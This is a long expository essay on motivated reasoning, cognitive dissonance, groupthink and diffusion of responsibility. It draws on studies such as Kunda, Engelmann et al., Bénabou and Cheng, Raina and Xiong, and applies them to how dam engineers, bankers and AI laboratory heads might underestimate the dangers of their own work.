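A laboratory head who puts the risk from her own machine at 2% and from everyone else's at 10% may just know her own work better. But she also wants the 2% to be right, and that may have helped her arrive at it. If so, her optimism comes from wishful thinking, a form of motivated reasoning in which the conclusion a person wants to reach is that the future will be good.

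### Building a case for the wanted conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a conclusion can't simply choose to believe it. They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if the case seems good enough. They search their memory for facts that support it, choose rules of inference that favour it, and sometimes make up new theories to justify it. This feels like ordinary thinking to them. They don't notice the facts they failed to look for, or realise that they might have justified the opposite conclusion just as well.

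Kunda and two colleagues tested the claim about memory. They led some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall how they had behaved. The students led to value introversion recalled introverted episodes faster and listed more of them. But the effect was limited when the researchers selected extraverts and introverts beforehand. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted after extraversion was praised than after introversion was praised, but the extraverts always rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

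Motivated reasoning is easier when terms are vague. David Dunning and his colleagues found that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits they can define to suit themselves, such as sensitivity. The tendency weakened when the researchers supplied a definition. Similarly, an engineer may find it easier to call a dam "acceptably safe" than to dismiss a factor of safety of 1.09.

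People can also demand more proof of news they don't want. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told volunteers they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. As Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts, each volunteer put saliva on a test strip and watched to see if it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The volunteers who hoped for green waited much longer before they accepted the result.

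Nobody had to misread the strip for this to happen. Double-checking only bad news can badly mislead a person. For example, an inspector might use a stability test that wrongly passes an unsafe dam one time in five. If she accepts the first result, an unsafe dam has a 20% chance of passing. If she accepts any pass but reruns a fail up to twice, and the errors are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. She has done more testing than a colleague who stops after one run, and she could defend each rerun as caution.

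Kunda also reviewed ways of making people more careful. People who expect to justify their judgements to others rely less on first impressions and stereotypes. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, this worked only if people were told they would have to justify themselves before they were shown the evidence. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their verdict, made no difference. The people in these studies had no stake in the answer, so someone with a contract to lose may be harder to make careful.

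### Cognitive dissonance and dangerous jobs

Sometimes people want to believe something because of what they have already done. Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957, thought that people find it unpleasant to hold two beliefs that clash, and change one of them to get relief. If one of the beliefs is that they have done something, the other is easier to change.

In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a tedious task and then tell someone that it was fun. Students paid $1 to say this later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 for students who had not recommended it. Those paid $20 hardly changed their minds (−0.05), presumably because the money was reason enough for what they had said.

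According to Kunda, later researchers narrowed the theory. Dissonance seems to arise only when people freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because this threatens their view of themselves as decent and intelligent. Someone who helps build a technology she thinks is dangerous may well meet these conditions. But the change in belief is usually partial. Volunteers who endorsed police brutality on campus ended up less opposed to it than other people, but still opposed. Dissonance might likewise reduce an engineer's worry without making her confident.

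On Festinger's theory, an engineer with a very high salary has less need to think her work is safe than a colleague who took a pay cut to do it, because she can tell herself that she does it for the money. The $20 result therefore fits badly with the common suspicion that high pay leads people to convince themselves their work is safe.

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens built an economic model of cognitive dissonance. *Cognitive Dissonance Explains Certain Economic Behaviors*, a summary from the American free-market foundation FEE, describes workers who take hazardous jobs for the higher wages. They convince themselves that the jobs are not hazardous, and so do not buy the available safety equipment.

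In the model, people do this when the comfort outweighs the harm from the mistakes it leads to. Suppose fear of an accident spoils a worker's year as much as losing $500 would. A $100 set of protective gear would cut his expected losses from injury by $400 but would not ease his fear, so going without it costs him $300 a year. If he convinces himself that the job is safe, he escapes the fear and skips the gear, and he is $200 better off by his own values. If the fear were only as bad as losing $200, he would do better to stay afraid and buy the gear. A worker who has no way to protect himself gives up nothing by feeling safe, so in the model he is the most likely to deceive himself.

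Viscusi and O'Conner (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, describe workers who take jobs without fully understanding the danger, learn about it from experience, and quit if the wage doesn't make up for it. Viscusi had found in 1979 that workers' perceptions of danger tended to match the injury risk in their industry, and that those who saw a danger earned extra pay. In the later study, he and O'Conner showed chemical plant workers the warning label of a chemical they might have to handle. Those who read about a hazardous chemical, such as asbestos, thought their jobs were more dangerous, and many said they would want more money or would leave.

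Economists disagree about how much extra pay workers get for danger. In *Job Safety*, Viscusi estimates it at about $245 billion a year in the United States (in 2004 dollars), or 5% of all wages. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reports that studies generally find extra pay for the risk of death but have mixed results for the risk of injury. One reason may be that people who mind danger less are more willing to take risky jobs. In *Risk without reward* (2023), Dorman and Boden deny that higher wages fully compensate workers for the risks they face.

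Even a large and undisputed wage premium for dangerous work would not refute Akerlof and Dickens, because the workers in their model also want more money before they take the job and deceive themselves only later. Stronger evidence against the model is that people leave dangerous jobs after learning how dangerous they are. But we can infer little from this about the people who stay, who may be well paid, unafraid or self-deceived.

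Seabury and colleagues also describe two studies by Zimolong of how workers judge the risks of their own tasks. Construction workers underestimated the risks of routine tasks and overestimated those of tasks they rarely did or did not fully understand. Railway shunters, who couple and uncouple wagons, also underestimated routine dangers but overestimated the danger of tasks with a bad reputation. A wish to feel safe should have lowered their estimates for frightening tasks at least as much as for routine ones. Familiarity, which also helped make damaged O-rings look normal, explains these results better than dissonance does.

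### Patterns that might bring a shock

A better test of wishful thinking changes what people want to be true but keeps the evidence the same. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) did this in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, volunteers in Amsterdam had one wrist wired to a device that gave electric shocks. They had set the shocks to a strength they rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. A striped patch flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether the stripes leaned left or right. They knew in advance which direction could bring a shock. If the stripes leaned that way, they had a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered.

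Volunteers earned money for correct answers and no answer could prevent a shock, so they did best by reporting what they saw. But a volunteer who dreaded the shock might persuade herself that the patch had tilted in the safe direction. She would then be right less often about patches that signalled a possible shock and more often about patches that did not. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of patch. They ran the other experiments online and used monetary losses instead of shocks.

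| Experiment | People | What they judged | What they feared | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | tilt of one patch | electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | tilt of one patch | losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | overall tilt of eight patches | losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 600 | tilt of one patch | losing 50p, or failing to gain it | about 14 for losses, about −5 for gains |

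Across the first four experiments, people were right about harmless patterns 78.1% of the time and about threatening ones 69.8% of the time. Some people were biased towards the bad news instead. These individual differences were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between people's bias in one half of the trials and their bias in the other.

The bias does not seem to depend on participants thinking that their answers controlled the losses. When Engelmann and colleagues asked, 81% correctly said that their answers had no effect, and these people showed about as much bias as the rest (8.3 points against 9.7). Carelessness caused by fear does not seem to explain the bias either. If it did, people should have done clearly worse on average when a loss was possible than when none was, but the difference was 2.7 points in one experiment and almost nothing in another.

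The bias was larger when the pattern was harder to read. With electric shocks, it was about 2.5 points for patches with an easy or medium tilt and about 8 points for the hardest ones. The bias also increased with difficulty in the next three experiments, which each made the task difficult in a different way.

Engelmann and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which people choose the belief that gives them the best balance of comfort and accuracy. Suppose the evidence says that the bad pattern appeared with probability p, and a person lowers her belief to p − x. She saves herself σqZx of anxiety. Here Z is how bad the shock is, q is the chance of a shock after a bad pattern, and σ is how much waiting for it troubles her. Being wrong costs her (M/2)x² of the bonus M that she expects for accuracy. Deceiving herself also takes effort, which costs her λx², and λ is larger when the evidence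 is clear. Her net gain is

σqZx − (M/2 + λ)x²,

which is greatest when x = σqZ / (M + 2λ). The same shift makes her more accurate when the harmless pattern appears, so the gap between the two rates is twice as large:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ).

With σZ = 0.3, q = 1/3 and M = 1, the top of the fraction is 0.2. If the evidence is fairly clear and λ is 0.5, W is 0.2/2, a bias of 10 percentage points. If the evidence is less clear and λ falls to 0.1, W is 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percentage points.

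Two of the model's other predictions failed. A larger bonus should reduce wishful thinking, and raising M from 1 to 20 in the murkier case would cut it from 17 points to 1. But when Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus from 10p to £8 in the second experiment, the bias went from 16.6 points to 17.0. Participants had noticed the larger bonus, since they took longer over their answers and said they concentrated harder. The model also implies that a loss 50 times as bad produces 50 times the bias. When the possible loss rose from 10p to £5, people reported more anxiety, but the bias grew by only about 2.7 points, which could be chance.

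The bonus did help some people in the fourth experiment, where they had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots and could count them. Among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, a larger bonus reduced wishful thinking. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no clear bias. People decided for themselves whether to count, so the counters may have differed from the others in other ways. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can freely deceive themselves up to some limit but not beyond it, and that the clarity of the evidence sets the limit. If so, rewarding people for being right will make them less biased only if they can respond by getting better evidence. A dam inspector might take better readings, but someone estimating the risk of human extinction has no past extinctions to count.

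The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50p each time the bad pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50p each time the good pattern appeared, so both groups could expect to end up with £8. Only the group facing losses showed wishful thinking. The other group was slightly pessimistic, perhaps because people who correctly predicted that they would miss a gain still received the accuracy bonus. People who described themselves as liking risk showed little of this pessimism, which fits that explanation.

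This result suggests that fear of what a technology might do, or of losing a job or a company, is more likely to distort people's judgement of its safety than the hope of getting rich from it. But the volunteers were judging patterns over a few seconds and could do nothing to prevent the harm. Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether people would deceive themselves less if they could pay to prevent it, much as some people can choose to leave a project.

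### Debaters who draw their side by lot

People who work on a risky project often have to defend it to others, and this alone may change what they believe. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assign debaters at random to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment is random, the two sides start out with similar beliefs on average, so any difference just before the debate must come from having to argue their side.

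One motion was that the house regrets the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that a factual claim related to the motion was true. For this motion, the claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area for their country. They also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

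Debaters were more likely to believe facts that helped their side, and more confident that their side had the better case. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If half of all debaters accepted a claim, an effect of this size would mean that roughly 56 in 100 accepted it on the side it helped and 44 in 100 on the side it hurt. The evidence that debaters favoured a charity on their side was only weak. Schwardmann and colleagues note that these effects are about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. Still, on two of the three measures, having to argue a side divided debaters more than their own politics did.

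After an hour of hearing the other side, debaters could list more of their opponents' arguments, but their bias was not noticeably smaller. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce it either. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts but just as overconfident in their side. The expert judges at these competitions predicted the effect, so a community can know about a bias and still have it.

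Part of the cause was that debaters thought of more arguments for their own side and did not allow for this when judging the whole case. That could happen even to someone who didn't care which side was right. But debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side also scored better, so people can gain from believing what they say. An engineer who writes the safety case for her own project has far longer than 15 minutes to persuade herself, though these experiments can't show whether the effect grows with time.

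### Experts and their employers

In surveys in the 1990s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked toxicologists about the dangers of chemicals. Those who worked in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities did.

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero reported a much larger difference among review articles on passive smoking. Of 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The reviews' quality, topic, date and peer-review status did not explain the gap.

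Both findings show that it is wise to ask who pays an expert, but neither shows that the money changed anyone's mind. Some of the tobacco reviewers may have written things that they did not believe. Others may have got the industry's money because they already doubted the danger. At Brumadinho, a survey would have found Vale's inspector more reassuring than the two firms that had refused to sign, even if nobody at any of the firms had changed their mind. Experts choose employers too, and a toxicologist who thinks most chemicals are harmless will be happier in industry than one who doesn't. (The least worried people may select themselves into a whole field in the same way.)

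Following the same toxicologists from before they changed jobs until some years afterwards would be more informative. If their estimates of danger fell after they moved into industry and rose after they left it, the difference could not be due only to less worried toxicologists choosing industry jobs. But they might have learned something in industry that university toxicologists didn't know.

### Motive or prior belief

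Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s made a similar objection to all the existing laboratory research on motivated reasoning. They argued that people might draw flattering conclusions because their prior beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Some theorists thought no experiment could settle the matter.

Reasoning that looks motivated can simply reflect different starting beliefs. Edwards (1996) describes the prior belief effect, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty each find the arguments for their own side more convincing. Some of this effect follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose two toxicologists read a study that finds a chemical harmful. Beforehand, both think there is a 50% chance that the study is sound and its answer right, and a 50% chance that it is flawed and its answer no better than a coin toss. One, who works in industry, puts the chance of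 harm at 10%, and the other, who works at a university, puts it at 90%. After reading the study, the industry toxicologist should put the chance that it is sound at 17%, and the university toxicologist should put it at 64%.

She and her colleague have both moved towards what the study found, she from 10% to 25% and her colleague from 90% to 96%, though to an outsider she would seem to be making excuses for her employer. If she had instead become more convinced that the chemical was safe, her prior belief could not have explained it in this example.

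The same difficulty arises, with higher stakes, in research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study in which such people were optimistic about their health and reluctant to take a test that would tell them whether they would get the disease. This is consistent with wishful thinking, but the study can't show that wanting to be healthy caused their optimism, or that they avoided the test out of fear, because nobody had varied what they wanted to believe.

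Accusing someone of bias is usually also a moral criticism. MacCoun (1998) connects the indignation in such accusations with the norms of science described by the sociologist Robert Merton, one of which is that investigators should put their prejudices aside. This indignation makes it tempting to stop once one has found a motive, even though motives are easy to find on either side of a dispute. An inspector who passes a dam may want to keep the client, and one who fails it may want to avoid blame. The head of an AI company who plays down the danger may be protecting profits, and one who talks it up may be advertising how powerful the product is. If we would have found a motive whatever they said, finding one is very little evidence about whether they are right.

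A firm could test its inspectors for bias as the experiments did, by giving two teams the same readings from a dam, telling only one team that a valuable contract depends on the result, and comparing their estimates. To reduce the bias, it could make inspectors write down before they start how many tests they will run and what result would count as a failure. This would stop them from rerunning only the tests whose results they dislike.

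Motivated reasoning does not easily explain why someone would say that her work has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still go on with it. If her wish to continue had biased that estimate, it should have made it lower. But it might have biased a different belief. On Kunda's account, people can move furthest towards the conclusion they want where there is least evidence against it. The difference her stopping would make, d, depends on what her rivals would do if she stopped, which she can't observe while she carries on. She could keep her 10% estimate and still justify continuing by persuading herself that stopping would change nothing. She might also be right that her rivals would go ahead without her. One sign of bias would be that she had looked much harder for evidence of this than for evidence that they would also stop.

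## How groups come to deny a risk together

People who want their project to be safe usually work with colleagues who want the same thing and have seen the same warnings. Members of a close-knit group can want to agree so much that they stop looking realistically at the alternatives. The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, and the psychologist Irving Janis made it famous in 1972 as a name for this behavior. Janis studied American foreign policy, comparing decisions that ended in disaster, such as the 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, with better ones, such as the response to the Cuban missile crisis.

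*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) lists the eight symptoms of groupthink that Janis described. Members think they can't fail, explain away warnings together, assume they are in the right, and hold crude stereotypes of outsiders. They put pressure on dissenters, keep their own doubts quiet, and mistake the silence for agreement. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome views away from the group. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for instance, Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, objected in private memos but said little in meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside and told him not to push his objections further.

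Janis's description of these symptoms has held up better than his theory of what causes them. He thought the main cause was cohesion, or how close-knit the group is. In a laboratory test that Matie Flowers published in 1977, teams whose leader pushed his own view early proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, as Janis would have predicted, but close-knit teams did no worse than teams of strangers. When Philip Tetlock and his colleagues rated historical accounts of Janis's cases in 1992, they similarly found that groupthink was associated with faulty procedures but not with cohesion. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected in 1993 that most of the support for groupthink came from accounts of failed decisions, in which anyone who looks for ignored warnings will find some. After reading newly released records, Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that Kennedy and Johnson had cared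 more about protecting their political standing than about keeping harmony among their advisers.

The symptoms are worth watching for, but they don't explain why some groups acknowledge bad news and others deny it. Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on members wanting to agree.

### Ten partners and a piece of bad news

In Bénabou's model, every member of a group sees the same news about a joint project. If the news is bad, each member either accepts it or puts it out of mind. Each then decides whether to keep working, and feels hope or dread while waiting for the outcome. How well each member does depends partly on what the others did. Nobody has private information or gains by agreeing with the others, so neither imitation nor peer pressure can produce shared denial in the model.

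In simplified form, a member puts the bad news out of mind when

s(G − P) > C.

G is the result she expects if she ignores the news, and P is the result she expects if she faces it. s is how much hope or dread she feels during the wait for each point of expected gain or loss. C is the harm denial does her, including the strain of not thinking about the news and the loss from working on a project she should have dropped. The other members affect her choice through P.

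A hypothetical firm has ten partners. After good news they would all go on, and each would end up with 100 points, so a partner who ignores bad news expects 100. In this example, s is a quarter. If she denies the bad news, she loses 19 points to strain and 6 to wasted work.

Suppose the bad news is that the product is dangerous, and each partner who goes on takes 4 points from every partner, including herself. A partner who denies the news then loses 19 + 6 + 4, or 29 points, by doing so. If the other nine accept the news and stop, the truth is that she will get nothing, and denial improves her wait by a quarter of 100, or 25 points. That is less than 29, so she accepts the news too. If the other nine carry on, the truth is that she will lose 36 points whatever she does. Denial then improves her wait by a quarter of 136, or 34 points, which is more than 29, so she denies the news too.

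Now suppose the news is only that the product is disappointing. Each partner who goes on still adds 4 points for everyone, though she loses more from the work than she gains. So this time the others' delusion makes the truth easier to bear.

| Effect of each partner who goes on | Cost of denial | Comfort from denial if the others face the news | Comfort from denial if the others deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
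| Takes 4 points from everyone | 29 | 25, so she faces it | 34, so she denies it |
| Adds 4 points for everyone | 21 | 25, so she denies it | 16, so she faces it |

Under what Bénabou calls the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle, denial spreads when it hurts other people and is self-limiting when it helps them. He cites Enron and Lehman Brothers as examples of harmful denial. His example of the harmless kind is bank staff making ordinary mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession.

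With the dangerous product, the ten partners could all face the news or all deny it, and neither pattern gives any of them a reason to break away. In the full model, members also know that they tend to ignore bad news, so they don't entirely trust their own hopes. Both patterns can then exist in the same group if

(1 − q)(G − B) < (1 − a)(−B),

where q is the chance that the news is good, B is each member's result if everyone goes on after bad news, and a is the share of her result that depends on her own work. For the partners, B is −40 and a is 0.1. If q is 0.9, the left side is 14 and the right side is 36, so the condition holds easily. (Members must also care about hope and dread to a moderate degree, as these do.) Bénabou concludes that the groups most at risk have members who can't easily leave and a project that usually pays well but occasionally ends in disaster. He gives new and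 complex technologies as an example.

### Leaders and dissenters

Some people's delusions harm their colleagues more than other people's do. Suppose instead that one partner runs the firm, and that a junior partner loses 30 points if she carries on but only 6 if the eight other juniors all do. If only the boss denies the danger, denying it too improves his wait by a quarter of 130, or 32.5 points, which is more than the 29 he loses by it. If all the other juniors deny it but the boss doesn't, denial would gain him only 26.5, so he stays realistic. The juniors can do the boss little harm, so their beliefs hardly affect hers. Beliefs therefore pass down a hierarchy in Bénabou's model, because a worker may lose his job if his manager overinvests, while a manager loses little if her workers try too hard.

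A simpler explanation is that subordinates pretend to agree because they are afraid of the boss. Bénabou replies that people who were pretending would still protect themselves when nobody was watching. Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in Enron shares, and most never moved the money, though they could have done so at nearly any point. This is some evidence that they sincerely believed in the company, but they may have left the money alone out of habit, as many people do with their pensions.

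The model also explains why an organisation might protect dissenters and later try to silence them. Before any news arrives, the ten partners should all want a rule that protects whoever brings up a danger. If they face bad news together, they stop and lose nothing, but if they all deny it, each loses 40 points on top of the strain and the wasted work. A partner who expects a protected dissenter to bring the news up again also has less reason to deny it.

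Suppose the partners have denied the news, done the work and are waiting for the result. A dissenter who convinces them at this stage makes them expect a loss of 40 instead of a gain of 100. Each of them loses 35 points through lost hope and new dread, and it is too late to save anything, so they would all rather not hear the warning. If it comes while they can still stop, they may be better off listening, but Bénabou notes that they would have to change course together and may suspect the dissenter's motives. Even then, people who dislike dread enough will refuse to listen.

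### When nobody can leave

Bénabou mentions global warming as a problem where each person's fate depends on what others do. Applying his model to a technology that could kill everyone is an inference, not one of his results. Nobody could leave the group at risk, and each person's fate would depend almost entirely on other people's choices. Denial should therefore spread easily, both within firms and between rivals.

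When the head of a laboratory learns that her rivals will not stop, she has more reason to fear the truth, but she has learned nothing about how dangerous her own machine is. If she then lowers her estimate of that danger, she is reasoning as the dam engineer would if she began to think the dam was stronger because another firm would certify it. The race argument would then make the danger look smaller as well as making stopping seem pointless.

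Worse news can push a realistic group into denial. In Bénabou's model, a worse disaster makes each person's own mistakes more harmful, which encourages realism, but it also makes everyone else's mistakes more frightening, which encourages denial. The second effect can be stronger when people's fates are closely tied.

The main weakness of the inference is its assumption that dread grows with the harm. In the experiments on birds and medical grants, people's feelings hardly grew with the number of victims, so someone who thinks about extinction may feel too little dread to need relief from it. The model also fits poorly with people who say in public that their work might kill everyone, because they have not put the news out of mind, or not all of it.

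### Experiments on contagious ignorance

Bénabou also worked out a version in which people avoid learning the truth instead of forgetting it. Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025), in *Heads in the Sand*, tested that version in a preregistered laboratory experiment. Volunteers in groups knew that at the end of the session they would all either have to listen to distressing screams or hear nothing. Each chose whether to find out immediately which it would be or wait. The more members chose to find out immediately, the quieter any screams would be for the whole group.

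The researchers told some groups that 80% of an earlier group had avoided the information, and told others that only 20% had. The higher figure raised the share of avoiders that volunteers expected in their own group from 37% to 59%, and the share who avoided the information themselves from 24% to 33%. Volunteers who expected many avoiders also thought that learning bad news would feel worse, but not that learning good news would feel any different. Conformity does not easily explain this pattern, because it should have made learning less attractive whether the news was good or bad.

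Individual responses varied widely around the average. When Sonderegger and colleagues asked the volunteers what they would do for each possible share of avoiders, about 42% always wanted to know and just under 9% never did. Around 40% let their choice depend on the others, but only half of these became more avoidant as avoidance spread. The other half became less avoidant, perhaps because louder screams gave them more reason to help.

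In the researchers' simulations, the share of people who avoided information depended heavily on the mix of people in the group. In a group made up of people who follow others into ignorance, replacing 10% of members with people who always avoid information raised the typical share of avoiders from zero to 22%. Replacing 20% raised it to 100%. Real groups would presumably be more stable, since so many volunteers wanted to know regardless of what others chose. The experiment is good evidence that ignorance can spread in the way Bénabou described, but it involved unpleasant noises, not careers or lives, and did not test whether people forget bad news they already have.

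Denial can also spread because people take each other's confidence as evidence. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) reports two laboratory market experiments in which people bet heavily on outcomes they wanted. Other traders took these bets as a sign of better information, so trading made wishful thinking worse. A colleague's calm might mislead people in an office in the same way.

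### The bankers' own houses

The 2008 financial crisis allows a test outside the laboratory. Banks had been bundling home loans into securities to sell to investors, a business called mortgage securitization. House prices across twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30% by 2011.

Many people believe the bankers knew that a crash was coming and gambled with other people's money. Such a gamble can make sense for the banker. Suppose a deal earns a manager a $300,000 bonus but has a 20% chance of costing her bank $50 million and costing her $400,000 in lost pay. Her expected gain is $220,000, while the bank's expected loss is $10 million. She can go ahead without any false beliefs because she counts so little of the harm as her own, which makes r low in the inequality b > f × r × d × L.

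A securitization manager who knew about the housing bubble would still have been careful with her own house, because the losses would be hers. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) therefore used public records to examine the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level securitization managers. The managers' names came from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in 2006. The comparison groups were 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding, and 400 lawyers who did not practise real-estate law, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

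| | Securitization managers | Company analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Return lost by trading homes instead of keeping those owned in 2000 (percentage points, to 2010) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The managers did not sell early, and they bought more homes than the analysts or the lawyers did. The gap with the analysts was widest in 2005 and is unlikely to be due to chance, though the smaller gap with the lawyers could be. The gap with the analysts was even wider in Southern California, where the boom was much bigger than in New York, but only 52 people in the two groups combined owned homes there. Managers at firms that issued the securities lost about 6 points more by trading than managers at firms that invested in them. If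 the managers at the issuing firms had known they were selling bad securities into a market that would collapse, they should have done better with their own homes than the managers at the investing firms.

Cheng and colleagues tested several reasons a well-informed manager might still have bought a house. Large bonuses could have paid for the houses, but the analysts' incomes rose too, and the managers' purchases were no more cautious relative to their incomes. The managers also didn't shift more of the risk onto lenders. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the other groups did, and showed little preference for states where a lender can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. Once the crash came, they were quick to sell the houses they had bought in the boom, especially if they lost their jobs, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

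These results are strong evidence that the typical manager did not foresee the crash, but weaker evidence about what managers thought of the loans themselves. The managers were not poor borrowers with risky mortgages, and some people in the business called their own products garbage in emails that came out in lawsuits. A manager could have known that many of the loans were bad and still thought that house prices in general would hold up. The records also don't show whether any managers protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing shares.

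The managers' housing choices also do not prove that they were in denial. Cheng and colleagues allow that even a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble. In a preliminary 2012 draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, they reported that real-estate lawyers had done better with their own homes than the managers had. This suggests that people outside the banks could see something the managers missed, but it does not show whether the managers missed it because of hope, habit or their colleagues.

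### Knowing gambles and sincere delusion

Both explanations can be true of the same person. In a 2008 draft of *Groupthink*, Bénabou argued that overconfidence and gambling with other people's money or lives usually go together. A bonus gives a manager a reason to take the risk and a reason to believe it is small. A manager who knows she is gambling would respond to a larger personal penalty, but one who sincerely believes the risk is small expects never to face it. In Bénabou's model, a bigger stake in the outcome can even strengthen her denial. Cheng and colleagues likewise doubt that changing bankers' pay alone would prevent another crisis.

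The NASA engineers who gave Feynman a failure rate of 1 in 100 were closer to knowingly taking a gamble, while the managers who said 1 in 100,000 seem more likely to have sincerely believed the risk was that low. However, nobody checked how much either group would have bet on its estimate.

Someone who risks a catastrophe that would kill everyone also risks her own life, but she might still collect most of the gains, while hers would be only one of eight billion deaths. The method that worked for the bankers would not show whether she believed in the danger, for the same reason that the eclipse bet showed so little.

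## Responsibility spread over many people

A person can judge a danger correctly and still think that preventing it is not up to her. Psychologists often attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, but the term can describe three different situations. Suppose ten engineers know that a dam is unsafe. In the first situation, any one of them could stop the work by phoning the regulator, but each assumes that somebody else will. In the second, the certificate needs five signatures and nine engineers have already signed, so the tenth signature changes nothing. In the third, each engineer has approved one small saving on drainage that would be harmless by itself, but the ten savings together cause the dam to collapse.

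An engineer who leaves the phone call to others has lowered r in the inequality b > f × r × d × L, because she counts less of the harm as her own. The engineer with the tenth signature may feel fully responsible for whatever she causes, but her d is zero because her choice does not decide whether the dam gets its certificate. In the case of the small savings, every engineer has contributed to the collapse, and it is unclear how much of the harm each should count as her own.

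### Leaving it to someone else

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané wanted to explain why 38 neighbours had reportedly watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without helping her. The New York Times later admitted that it had "grossly exaggerated" the number of witnesses and what they had perceived (Lumen Learning, *Group Behavior*), but the experiment doesn't depend on the story.

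Students at New York University sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. One voice, a recording, mentioned a tendency to have seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so nobody could find out what the others were doing. The main results come from 52 women.

| Other people she thought could hear | Women | Reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Average time to report |
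|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the women who thought they were alone eventually reported the emergency, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Participants also said that other people's presence had not affected what they did, so someone whose sense of responsibility has weakened may not know it.

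Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share the responsibility and any blame, and can assume that somebody has already gone for help. That assumption is a belief about whether acting would make a difference. A woman who thought another student was already in the corridor might have felt entirely responsible and still seen no point in getting up. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from a weaker sense of responsibility.

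Later research found a smaller effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of all people help overall, that means about 59 in 100 help when alone and 41 in 100 help when others are present.

The effect was weaker still in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer and three colleagues, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and find it more alarming, and that other bystanders can sometimes offer physical support.

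People will not necessarily take more responsibility for a technology because it is more dangerous. A dam with a factor of safety of 1.09 looks much like a safe one, and people feel little alarm at a danger they know only as a number. If alarm is what overcomes the bystander effect, people would probably respond to a slow technical danger more as they did to the skinny man than to the large one.

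A weaker sense of responsibility in each person also need not leave the victim without help. If each of n people helps with probability P, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − P)^n.

In Darley and Latané's groups, the chance that at least one person would report before the voice cut off works out to 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. Each person was less willing to act in a larger group, but the extra people almost exactly made up for this, although help would have come more slowly at first in the largest group.

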